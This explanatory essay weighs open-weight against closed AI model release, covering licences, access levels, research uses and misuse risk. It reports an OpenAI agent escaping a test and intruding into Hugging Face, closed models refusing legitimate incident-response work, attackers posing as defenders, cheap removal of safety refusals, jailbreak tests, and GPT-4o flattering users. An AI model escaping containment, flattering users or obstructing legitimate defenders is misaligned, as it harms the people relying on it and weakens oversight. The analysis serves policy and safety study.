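# Open versus closed AI models, and what changes when the question becomes risk, deployment and infrastructure

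## What open and closed mean, from weights to running service

The terms open and closed usually describe two ways of making an AI model available. The developer of a closed model keeps every copy and sells access to it, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. The developer of an open model publishes it as a file that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. Meta has done this with Llama, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI have done it with Qwen and Kimi, respectively. Supporters of open release argue that it promotes research, competition and independence from a few large firms. Opponents answer that a developer cannot recall a file once others have copied it. Other critics think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing, because harm and power depend more on how people use models and who owns the hardware.

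The published file consists mostly of weights. A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts the text that should follow, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, software runs huge amounts of text through the model, measures how far off each prediction was and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The final weights determine how the model behaves, and they are enough to run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight.

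Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training on chosen examples to shift the model's behaviour. It changes the weights, so whoever holds the weights decides who may fine-tune the model.

### The path of a request

Suppose a small company writes a program that uses a closed model to summarise customer complaints. The program sends each complaint, with a key that identifies the company's account, through an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to a hosted model and receive its answers. The model developer's servers check the key and the account's rate limit, a cap on how much one customer may request. A filter may read the complaint and block it. If the complaint isn't blocked, the model runs on hardware that the developer owns or rents, and a second filter may read the answer before the program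 receives it. The developer can also log the exchange and look for patterns of abuse across an account. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes accounts, rate limits, filters and logging as common controls on hosted models.

Once the text leaves the company's machine, the developer can see it, change how the service handles it and refuse it. Months after launch, a closed developer can still update the filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor usage or shut the service down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The company has much less control and sees only what it sent and what came back. It can reword the request or, if the API offers fine-tuning, order a customised version on the developer's terms. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that an interface can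 also hide the layers on top of a model, so a user may blame the model for what a filter did.

If the company uses a downloaded model instead, it gets the weights from a model hub, a platform that stores and shares model files. The largest is Hugging Face, which has more than three million public models according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026). The download is the last point at which outsiders can easily intervene. The hub can remove the file, and the developer can require people to apply for access. Afterwards the company runs the model on its own machines, so nobody outside sees the complaint. The company can fine-tune the model, remove any filter that came with it, or keep the same version running for ten years. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a better version, but users decide whether to switch.

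Many people use open-weight models by sending requests to a hosting firm that runs the weights for them. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports, for instance, that Meta's model is available through Google's and Amazon's clouds and from the Dutch firm Nebius. The host checks customers' accounts and may filter and log their requests, much as the developer of a closed model would. Because the host controls these measures instead of the developer, a customer who dislikes one host can move to another or run the weights on its own machines. As a middle option, a company can rent bare machines from a cloud provider and run the model itself. The provider can end the rental but has no part in operating the model.

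### Safeguards in the model and around it

In all these cases the model is only the weights and the code that runs them. A system is a model with an interface, filters and account checks around it, and ChatGPT is the best-known example. A deployment is a system used in a particular setting. For the complaint summariser, the deployment includes its access to customer records, the staff who read its output, and any authority it has to issue refunds. People often say "the model" when they mean the system or the deployment, which causes a lot of confusion about safety.

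Safeguards divide along the same line, and some are in the model itself. A developer can fine-tune the model on examples of declining harmful requests, or have people rate its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. The developer can also leave material out of training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, before releasing the weights. The effect was modest. By Moonshot's own measurements, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released model solves 81% of the problems in a cybersecurity test named xdev-bench-hard, against 90.5% for the unrestricted version.

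Other safeguards are outside the model, such as account checks, rate limits, filters, logs and the ability to cut off a user's access. Most of these exist only on the servers of whoever runs the model, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. A filter can be distributed with the weights as separate software, but the user can disable it. Safeguards within the model are part of the weights and are included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can change them through further fine-tuning. Both sides of the debate accept these facts. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a strongly worded defence of open release, Frank does not dispute that users can remove the outer safeguards and modify the inner ones, but he disputes what follows from this.

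### Open weights, open source and conditional licences

"Open" also covers several arrangements between developer and user. The simplest is to release the weights under a permissive licence. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and resell the model with very few conditions, though they do not get the means to rebuild it.

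Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the code for preparing the data, training the model and running it. They need not publish the training data, only enough detail about it for a skilled person to build a substantially similar system. Few releases meet even that requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required detail about the data. The current model closest to meeting the definition is Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released in September 2025 with its weights, data and training code.

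Frank thinks the stricter standard matters little in practice, because most users can get the savings and the freedom to customise from the weights alone. That seems right for a business choosing a model. It is less convincing for a researcher trying to find out whether a model picked up some behaviour from its training data, which requires knowing what the data were.

Some developers publish weights under licences that impose conditions. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Metro Libre describes it, lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with two conditions. A firm that offers the model to others as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name in its interface. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 in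 July 2025 had only the display condition, according to Willison, so the terms have tightened. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) notes that the French developer Mistral also attached a revenue carve-out to its Medium 3.5 model.

Solaiman observes that licences are hard to enforce on downloaded models because the owner cannot see how people use them. The problem is greatest for licences that forbid harmful uses. A commercial condition such as Moonshot's is easier to enforce, since a hosting business of that size has to advertise.

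### The gradient of release

In a paper written at Hugging Face, Solaiman replaced the labels "open" and "closed" with six levels of access, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside get | Example from the period |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Fuller versions over time, with pauses to study the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
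| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Towards the bottom of the table, outsiders can study and audit more, and the developer can control less. The order is imperfect because staged release is a schedule more than a degree of access, and one model can pass through several rows within two weeks. Moonshot, for example, put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The stages also don't always go to plan. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

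Solaiman treats gating, the screening of who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Gating works better with hosting and APIs, where the developer can revoke access, than with downloads, which an approved user can pass on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023) puts gated and non-gated downloads on separate levels of its own scale.

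A developer that "goes open" has decided which components to publish, who may have them, when, and under what licence. Two developers can make quite different decisions and both be called open. These decisions don't fully determine whether people can actually use a component, which Solaiman and colleagues distinguish from whether it is available. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but just loading them at reduced precision takes at least eight high-end data-centre chips. By contrast, anyone with a phone can use a closed model that has a free chat window. In a talk on the same work, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) argued that an easy interface can lead to mass adoption of a closed model, including by bad actors.

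The two labels still mean something. Zhang concedes that the binary is reductive but keeps it because publishing the weights is a concrete and irreversible decision. At every more restricted level of access, the developer can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, it can do neither. "Open-weight" is the useful term because it marks the point on the gradient where the developer loses that control.

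### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full for fear of misuse. It released four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the risks. The largest, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November. The delay was less useful by then because two master's students had published their own copy in August, as Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* recounts. OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only through an API. Solaiman's survey shows a similar shift at other large companies in the following years, with the more powerful language models mostly closed and the small ones mostly open.

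Meta went against that trend in 2023 with Llama, and in 2024 its Llama 3.1 405B competed with closed models. Meta called Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative disagreed because the licence ruled out some uses and Meta had not disclosed where the training data came from.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers, under the permissive MIT licence. It rivalled closed American models and cost far less to run. Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie* dates the turn towards Chinese models from this release and cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face that found they accounted for 17.1% of a year's downloads on the Hugging Face hub, against 15.86% for American models. The debate over openness had been largely about misuse, but it was now also about national rivalry. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had started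 the debate by withholding GPT-2, published the weights of a new series, gpt-oss.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model yet. The leading Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, which also reported Moonshot's claim that it had come close to Anthropic's best model. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open weights that summer but decided against it.

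Releases since October have made it harder to classify companies as open or closed. On 12 October Meta announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which can run on a pair of Apple desktop computers, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company does not generally open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights. Moonshot still publishes the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with a great deal of further training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has already announced support for running it on Chinese-made chips.

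## The case for open release

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which is now the main statement of the case for open release. Microsoft organised the letter (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it on 24 July in his first post on X.

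On the first day, twenty-five organisations signed the joint letter against regulating open-weight AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 27 July about fifty had signed, including OpenAI and Google (Raymond, 2026, *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*). Willison counted 235 names on 2 August, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* puts the total above 270 within two weeks of the launch. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software to people who run open models, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the letter's arguments are right.

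The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories say prohibition is the wrong response. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, but accept that unlawful copying from closed models needs a legal remedy.

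The letter combines five arguments, and readers can accept some without the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in a reply that Anthropic published three days later. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

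### Access and cost

The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* points out that training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, which most startups, universities and governments can't afford. Anyone who downloads finished weights avoids that cost and pays only to run them. The letter adds that most tasks don't need the best model available. A company can use a small specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs one.

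The savings can be large. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November which found that American models cost up to 30 times more than Chinese ones per token, the unit of text that services bill for. In August, 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. It may overstate open-weight models' share of the wider market, since people who use a service for switching between models are probably more sensitive to price than most.

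Startups have made the same argument more urgently. Two days before the Microsoft letter, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 startups, by AI Central's count, arguing that they needed access to foreign open models to survive as businesses. The Trump administration also favours open weights because they give startups cheaper options, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

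The 30-fold figure is the widest gap in a comparison of API prices, where someone else runs the model in both cases. The congressional report did not calculate the cost of self-hosting. A company that runs its own model has to pay for chips and staff even when the model sits idle. Price per token also differs from price per task, because a cheaper model may need more tokens or attempts to get the same result.

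Free weights depend on somebody continuing to pay for training and giving away the result. Meta's decision in October to keep its best models closed shows that a developer can stop. The cost argument is therefore strong for the models that people can download now, but much weaker for the models of 2028.

### Competition

If a few companies own all the best models, they can set the price and decide who gets access. Publishing the weights takes away some of that power because several hosts can then offer the same model, and a customer can leave an expensive host without rebuilding around a different model. The letter also predicts more competition among chipmakers, cloud providers and application companies.

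Open weights also let companies build competing products of their own. Uren reports that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for a proprietary coding model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a closed developer will build only a limited number of harnesses, the software that equips a model for a particular job, while anyone can build one for an open model. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that turns Anthropic's Claude models into a programming product. The argument is a bit overstated, since outside companies also build products on closed models through APIs, although they depend on the developer's continued permission.

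The main difficulty is that competition among hosts does not fund the next model. Suppose a developer spends a billion dollars on training and publishes the weights. A rival host doesn't have to recover that cost, so it can charge less than the developer for the same model. Customers benefit, but the developer has less reason to train and release another model. Moonshot's requirement that large hosting businesses sign a separate agreement looks like an attempt to recover some of this money. Brookings acknowledges that investment in open-weight companies is far smaller than investment in OpenAI and Anthropic.

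Brookings also cites the Linux and Android operating systems as evidence that open systems can support very profitable businesses, though it calls the analogy imperfect. One important difference, at least for Linux, is that thousands of programmers and their employers can each contribute a small piece over many years, while a large training run needs one organisation, or a consortium, to commit the money up front.

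Amodei's qualified agreement therefore seems about right. Open weights increase competition to host, adapt and build on existing models, but they do less to increase the number of organisations that can afford to train a new frontier model.

### Control and continuity

A company that builds on a hosted model can lose it for reasons that have nothing to do with the company. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, out of service, as Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports. According to the security company Arms Cyber, Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign nationals from US citizens in real time, so it disabled the model for every customer worldwide about 72 hours after launch. Fable was back in use by July, but until then a business that had moved its work onto the model in those three days could only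 wait or switch to another. A government could still order a business to stop using downloaded weights, but no supplier could switch the model off remotely.

Running a model locally also keeps data inside the organisation and removes the need for a network connection. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, for which a delay of tens of milliseconds may be unacceptable and a lost connection could be worse. Some companies care more about being able to change the model. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" compared with the "full flexibility" of open ones.

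These benefits shrink when a hosting company runs the model, because the customer still sends its data to that company and is affected by its outages. The customer can leave and take any fine-tuned version whose weights it holds, but this falls short of the letter's claim that organisations can "control their own data".

Organisations that run their own models take on work that a closed developer would otherwise do. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the files, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails. The congressional report warns that ordinary security tests might still miss problems in Chinese models. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" and replies that any AI system could have hidden problems. He is right that the risk is not specific to China, but it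 means that a small company without DoorDash's security staff may control a model that it has no good way to check.

### Scrutiny and the software analogy

The letter begins with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now supports most of the internet. It later applies the comparison to safety, arguing that open-source software showed transparency can be more secure than obscurity. On this view, publishing a model's weights lets many outsiders find problems the developer missed.

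In software, a programmer reading the code of a web server might notice that one line doesn't check the length of an incoming message. She can see why this is dangerous, rewrite the line and send the correction to the program's maintainers. Other programmers read the change and confirm that it works. The maintainers then publish a new version, and users install it.

Model weights don't allow most of the inspection that source code does. Nobody can read through trillions of numbers and find the one that makes the model give bad medical advice. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and code, which few developers publish in full. A developer can train the fault out and release a new version, but outsiders can't confirm the repair by comparing the two sets of weights. They have to test the new model, and their tests may miss cases that matter.

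The new version also leaves existing copies unchanged. This is partly true of software too, since plenty of people run old versions with known security holes. But someone who runs an outdated web server is usually exposing themselves to attack, so they have a reason to update. Someone may keep an old model because it is unusually willing to help with a crime. The software analogy works fairly well for faults that hurt the user, such as wrong answers or insecure code, but badly for faults that the user can use to harm other people.

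### What researchers can do with weights

A better argument for outside scrutiny is that people can experiment on weights even if they can't read them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines when a study of a language model supports the conclusions researchers draw from it, and identifies three problems with closed models.

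The first is versioning. A result about a model is useful only if other people can test the same model, but developers change their services and retire old versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the GPT-3.5 test, because neither version is still available. A researcher who downloads a model's weights can keep that exact version for as long as she likes. The persistence of old copies makes a released model hard to correct, but it is very useful for repeating experiments.

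Open weights also help researchers identify which part of a system produced a result. A chat service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the model. If the service does well at arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the model or the calculator produced the correct answers. With the weights, she can run the model alone and then add the other parts one at a time.

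Closed services also return too little information. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, but a chat window shows only the text that the system selects. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. To test whether a model grasps the physical situation, a researcher can compare the probability it gives to "leaves", which would work as stuffing, with the probability it gives to "water", which would not. Asking the model which word is better is a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions. This limitation also matters in medicine, where a doctor would want to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis. A model can state a percentage when asked, but that number may not match the probability it calculated.

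The table gives their conclusions for different kinds of research.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if versions are stable | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the model from its surroundings | Yes |
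| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if the service also provides fuller outputs | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes |

The last row is marked "sometimes" because some questions, such as where a behaviour came from, may also require the training data or copies of the model from earlier in training. Lack of access to the training data can undermine simpler studies too, because a high test score may show only that the model had seen the questions before. Closed models are also sometimes the right ones to study. Research on how AI affects the public should look at the products the public uses, and most of those are closed.

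All this makes a strong case for giving researchers access, but it is less clear that everyone else needs the weights. A closed developer could return full probabilities, let researchers choose an exact version and promise to keep it available. It could also host access to the model's internal workings, as the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, already does for widely used open-weight models. But developers of closed models mostly don't offer these things, and Michaelov and colleagues know of none that provides the stable versions and assurances researchers need. Even if one did, it could refuse access to a critic or withdraw it after an embarrassing result. Published weights remove this dependence on the developer, which is probably the best reason to prefer them for research.

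### Defence against attackers

The letter's final argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find security weaknesses, simulate attacks and respond to them. This supports open weights in particular only if closed models won't reliably do that work. An incident shortly before the letter gave the signatories a good example.

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered an autonomous AI agent inside its systems, which turned out to be running on OpenAI models that had escaped an internal test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The investigators first tried leading commercial models through APIs. Their requests had to include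 real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers, blocked them. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Hugging Face says using AI this way let them do in hours what would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company, which would have been a good reason to do so even without the refusals.

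This case shows that the safeguards on leading closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender during a real emergency, and that an open model can be a good enough replacement. A single case can't show how often defenders have this problem. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had the expertise and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which a hospital or a small business might not have. The case also doesn't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, because the attacking models were OpenAI's own, running with reduced refusals for the test.

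The safeguards still have a use, because a model that trusted everyone who claimed to be an investigator would be easy to abuse. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in other recent breaches persuaded models to help by pretending to do defensive work. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its narrower advice was that defenders should choose and check a capable self-hosted model before an attack happens.

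A closed developer can also address this problem by verifying its customers and relaxing safeguards for trusted defenders. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told CNA that developers should move towards controlled access rather than simply remove their guardrails. Such access might have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had already been enrolled with the right provider. But defenders must apply in advance and be accepted by the developer, and sensitive data would still leave their own systems. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, warned that restrictions on legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage as long as attackers can get capable models elsewhere. His point is strongest when good open models already exist, and it gives less support to releasing a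 new model more capable than anything attackers have.

In the Anthropic reply, Amodei objects that broad access need not favour defenders. In cybersecurity, both sides can use the same model to look for the same flaw, and a defender who finds it first can often fix it quickly. Biology may be very different. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Giving everyone the same model would not remove that difference, because much of the delay comes from testing, manufacturing and distribution, which better advice alone can't eliminate.

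This worry is about what models might do, and Amodei does not claim to have shown that any open model can do it now. It still exposes a gap in the letter, which supports its claim about defence with examples from cybersecurity and does not discuss biology. The case for releasing a model that helps people repair software does not necessarily justify releasing one that helps people design viruses.

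Amodei does not want to ban open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter also supports rigorous evaluation but favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Under that approach, the developer of a hosted model could tighten its safeguards after evidence of harm appeared, but thousands of people might already have downloaded an open-weight model by then.

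## The case against open release, and whether safeguards survive it

The safety case against open release has four premises.

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Nobody can monitor what people do with them on private machines.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
4. Some models can help people cause serious harm.

If all four premises hold for a model, publishing it gives its dangerous abilities to anyone with suitable hardware, and the developer can't take them back. The first two hold for every open-weight model. Researchers have tested the third in some detail. The fourth holds only for some models, so the argument gives no reason to withhold a model that sorts invoices. The argument also leaves out whether people could get the same help elsewhere, which matters a great deal when a developer is deciding whether to publish.

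Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" (Krikorian, 2026, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*). Anthropic published a milder version of his argument in July 2026. In it, Amodei writes that open-weight models "potentially" present a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He is concerned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

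He calls this his secondary concern. His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. For that purpose, it makes no difference whether the weights are open. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

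This is partly why he rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning biological attacks, so the ban would restrict the wrong people. It would also protect American AI companies, including his own, from competition. He accepts that the tests he wants before release might not show open models to be riskier.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, similarly argues that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer permanently loses the controls that come with hosting the model. AISI also credits open models with benefits, and some of its own safety research depends on having the weights.

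### Recall and monitoring

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. People outside OpenAI found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it published that August, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. The GPT-4o fault did not involve criminal misuse, so the ability to recall a model also protects ordinary users.

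Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks closed developers exaggerate the value of this control. He argues that the power to revoke access comes from the API contract, so it applies only to a developer's customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers. The companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are mostly beyond Washington's reach anyway. Mozilla signed the Microsoft letter, so Krikorian is defending a position his employer already holds.

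If Anthropic bans an attacker from Claude, the attacker can switch to Kimi, which people can already download. But this only works if the open model is good enough for the attack. If a closed model is much more capable than any open one, an attacker who wants to use it needs an account, which the developer can close. Publishing the closed model's weights would let the attacker use it without an account.

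People with hostile purposes do open accounts. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. This counts against Krikorian's claim, because the laboratories did need to become customers, at least under false names. It also reflects poorly on monitoring, since they had collected 16 million exchanges by the time Anthropic disclosed the operation. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for a business customer.

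Stout generally favours open models, but he argues that the owner of an API is best placed to detect this kind of abuse because it can see new accounts, payments and query patterns. His argument is a reason to improve monitoring at closed developers, but it also supports the second premise, because nobody can see these signals when a model runs on a private machine.

Closed weights could also be leaked or stolen. A thief could run the model privately, alter it and ignore any revocation, just as someone who downloaded a published model could. The benefits of keeping weights closed therefore depend on the developer's security. Stout points out that in July 2026 OpenAI failed to keep its models inside a test environment, and says laboratories should fix such problems before they ask governments to restrict open models. That incident was not a theft of weights, and neither is distillation, which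 produces a different model that imitates the original.

Theft would usually spread a model less widely than publication. A government or criminal group that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself, while a developer that publishes them gives them to everybody. The difference disappears if the thief posts the weights online or they leak to the public. So the possibility of theft makes closed models less safe than they appear, but it doesn't make publication harmless.

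### Removing refusals

Safety training mostly teaches a model when to decline a request. The model still has the knowledge needed to answer, and further training can make it answer again. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They think enough further training could undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them too burdensome for most attackers.

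Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tried to find out what the model could do after a determined attacker had retrained it. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

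The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests. The team then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking, to make it as capable as possible in each. On a test of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the version retrained for biology scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

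The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one and trailed it on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. The extra training in hacking made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the five simulated computer networks without hints.

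OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy says a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before OpenAI published the weights, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

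The safeguards failed almost completely in this case. OpenAI thought the release was acceptable because the model without them was still not capable enough to be very dangerous. The same reasoning won't justify releasing a much stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach High if progress continues, and that a series of releases could reach that level without any single one making a clear jump.

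The tests may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, although SecureBio helped OpenAI run some of the tests.

An attacker who only wants to remove refusals probably needs far less than a seven-figure budget. Researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown, Imperial College London and five other institutions evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. One tester reduced its refusals from 100% to 5% using less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work, and the model kept its core capabilities. These figures come from an automatically drafted newsletter item, *Kimi K2.5*, so they warrant more caution than OpenAI's, though both results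 support the same conclusion. According to the newsletter, the model was about as capable as GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 before any retraining but refused fewer dangerous requests.

A low refusal rate shows that a model will answer, but not that its answers would help anyone build a weapon. To find that out, someone has to test the model's capabilities after removing the refusals, as OpenAI did. Few developers seem to do this before they publish.

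### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 allow without alteration

For some harmful tasks, an attacker may not need to retrain the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as released. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of a set of 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It also resisted public jailbreaks moderately well. These are prompts written to get around refusals, and they often made the model's answers less detailed.

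CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. This time the requests had no openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request is worded than to what the resulting program could do.

Security professionals write exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse such tasks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July to investigate the attack on its systems, after closed models had refused much of the work. A model that is permissive about ambiguous security requests will help some defenders and some attackers, and it usually can't tell them apart.

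The biology results are harder to defend. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer would score the same as an equally detailed correct one.

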